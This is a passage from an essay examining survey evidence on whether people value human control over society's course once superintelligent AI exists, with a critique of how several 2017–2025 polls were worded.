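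Families would survive in a machine-run society, even if a robot could help with the children, but paid work, which came second in the survey, would not. People may have mentioned their jobs because they enjoyed them, were proud of their success or had others relying on them, and machines threaten some of these reasons more than others. The survey question also combined meaning with satisfaction, which may be why so many people mentioned money.

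What people left out of their answers is weak evidence of what they value. Someone who answers in a sentence or two will probably name what comes to mind first, and she might not think to mention her freedom or her country's self-government until she had lost them. Still, supporters of the meaning objection believe that having a say in humanity's course is central to a meaningful life, and most people don't seem to think of it when asked.

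### Who people want in charge

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded to reduce risks from powerful technologies, ran an online poll alongside his book of imagined futures. Thousands of people said who they thought should be in control once superintelligence arrived, which is almost exactly the question that divides transhumanists. Anyone who came across the poll could respond, and those who did were presumably much more interested in AI than most people, so their answers can't show what the public wants. "In control" could also mean anything from a veto to daily management.

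The institute commissioned a more representative survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It found that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until scientists had proved it safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on superintelligence and published these figures with a statement calling for a ban, which is a reason to examine the wording. "Safe and controllable" combines two conditions, and a society run by safe machines that people don't control would meet only the first. Someone who wanted only safety would have had to choose the same answer as someone who wanted human control for its own sake.

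In Pew's 2025 survey of 5,023 American adults, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, about six in ten wanted more control over how AI was used in their own lives, which is different from wanting control over the course of society. Half thought AI would worsen people's ability to form meaningful relationships, and only 5 per cent thought it would improve that ability.

In early 2025, Elon University asked about 300 technology experts how AI would change human traits by 2035. More of them expected AI to mainly harm people's sense of agency than to mainly help it, and the same was true of people's sense of identity and purpose. The university chose which experts to invite, so they don't represent the whole field, and they were predicting how other people would feel.

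These polls have the same freebie problem as the question about Boris, because none of them asked people to give anything up for control. A poll could test the weight premise by describing a machine certain to stay kind and asking how many years of healthy life people would give up to govern themselves instead. Many people who now want human control might turn out to want it mainly as protection against machines they don't trust.
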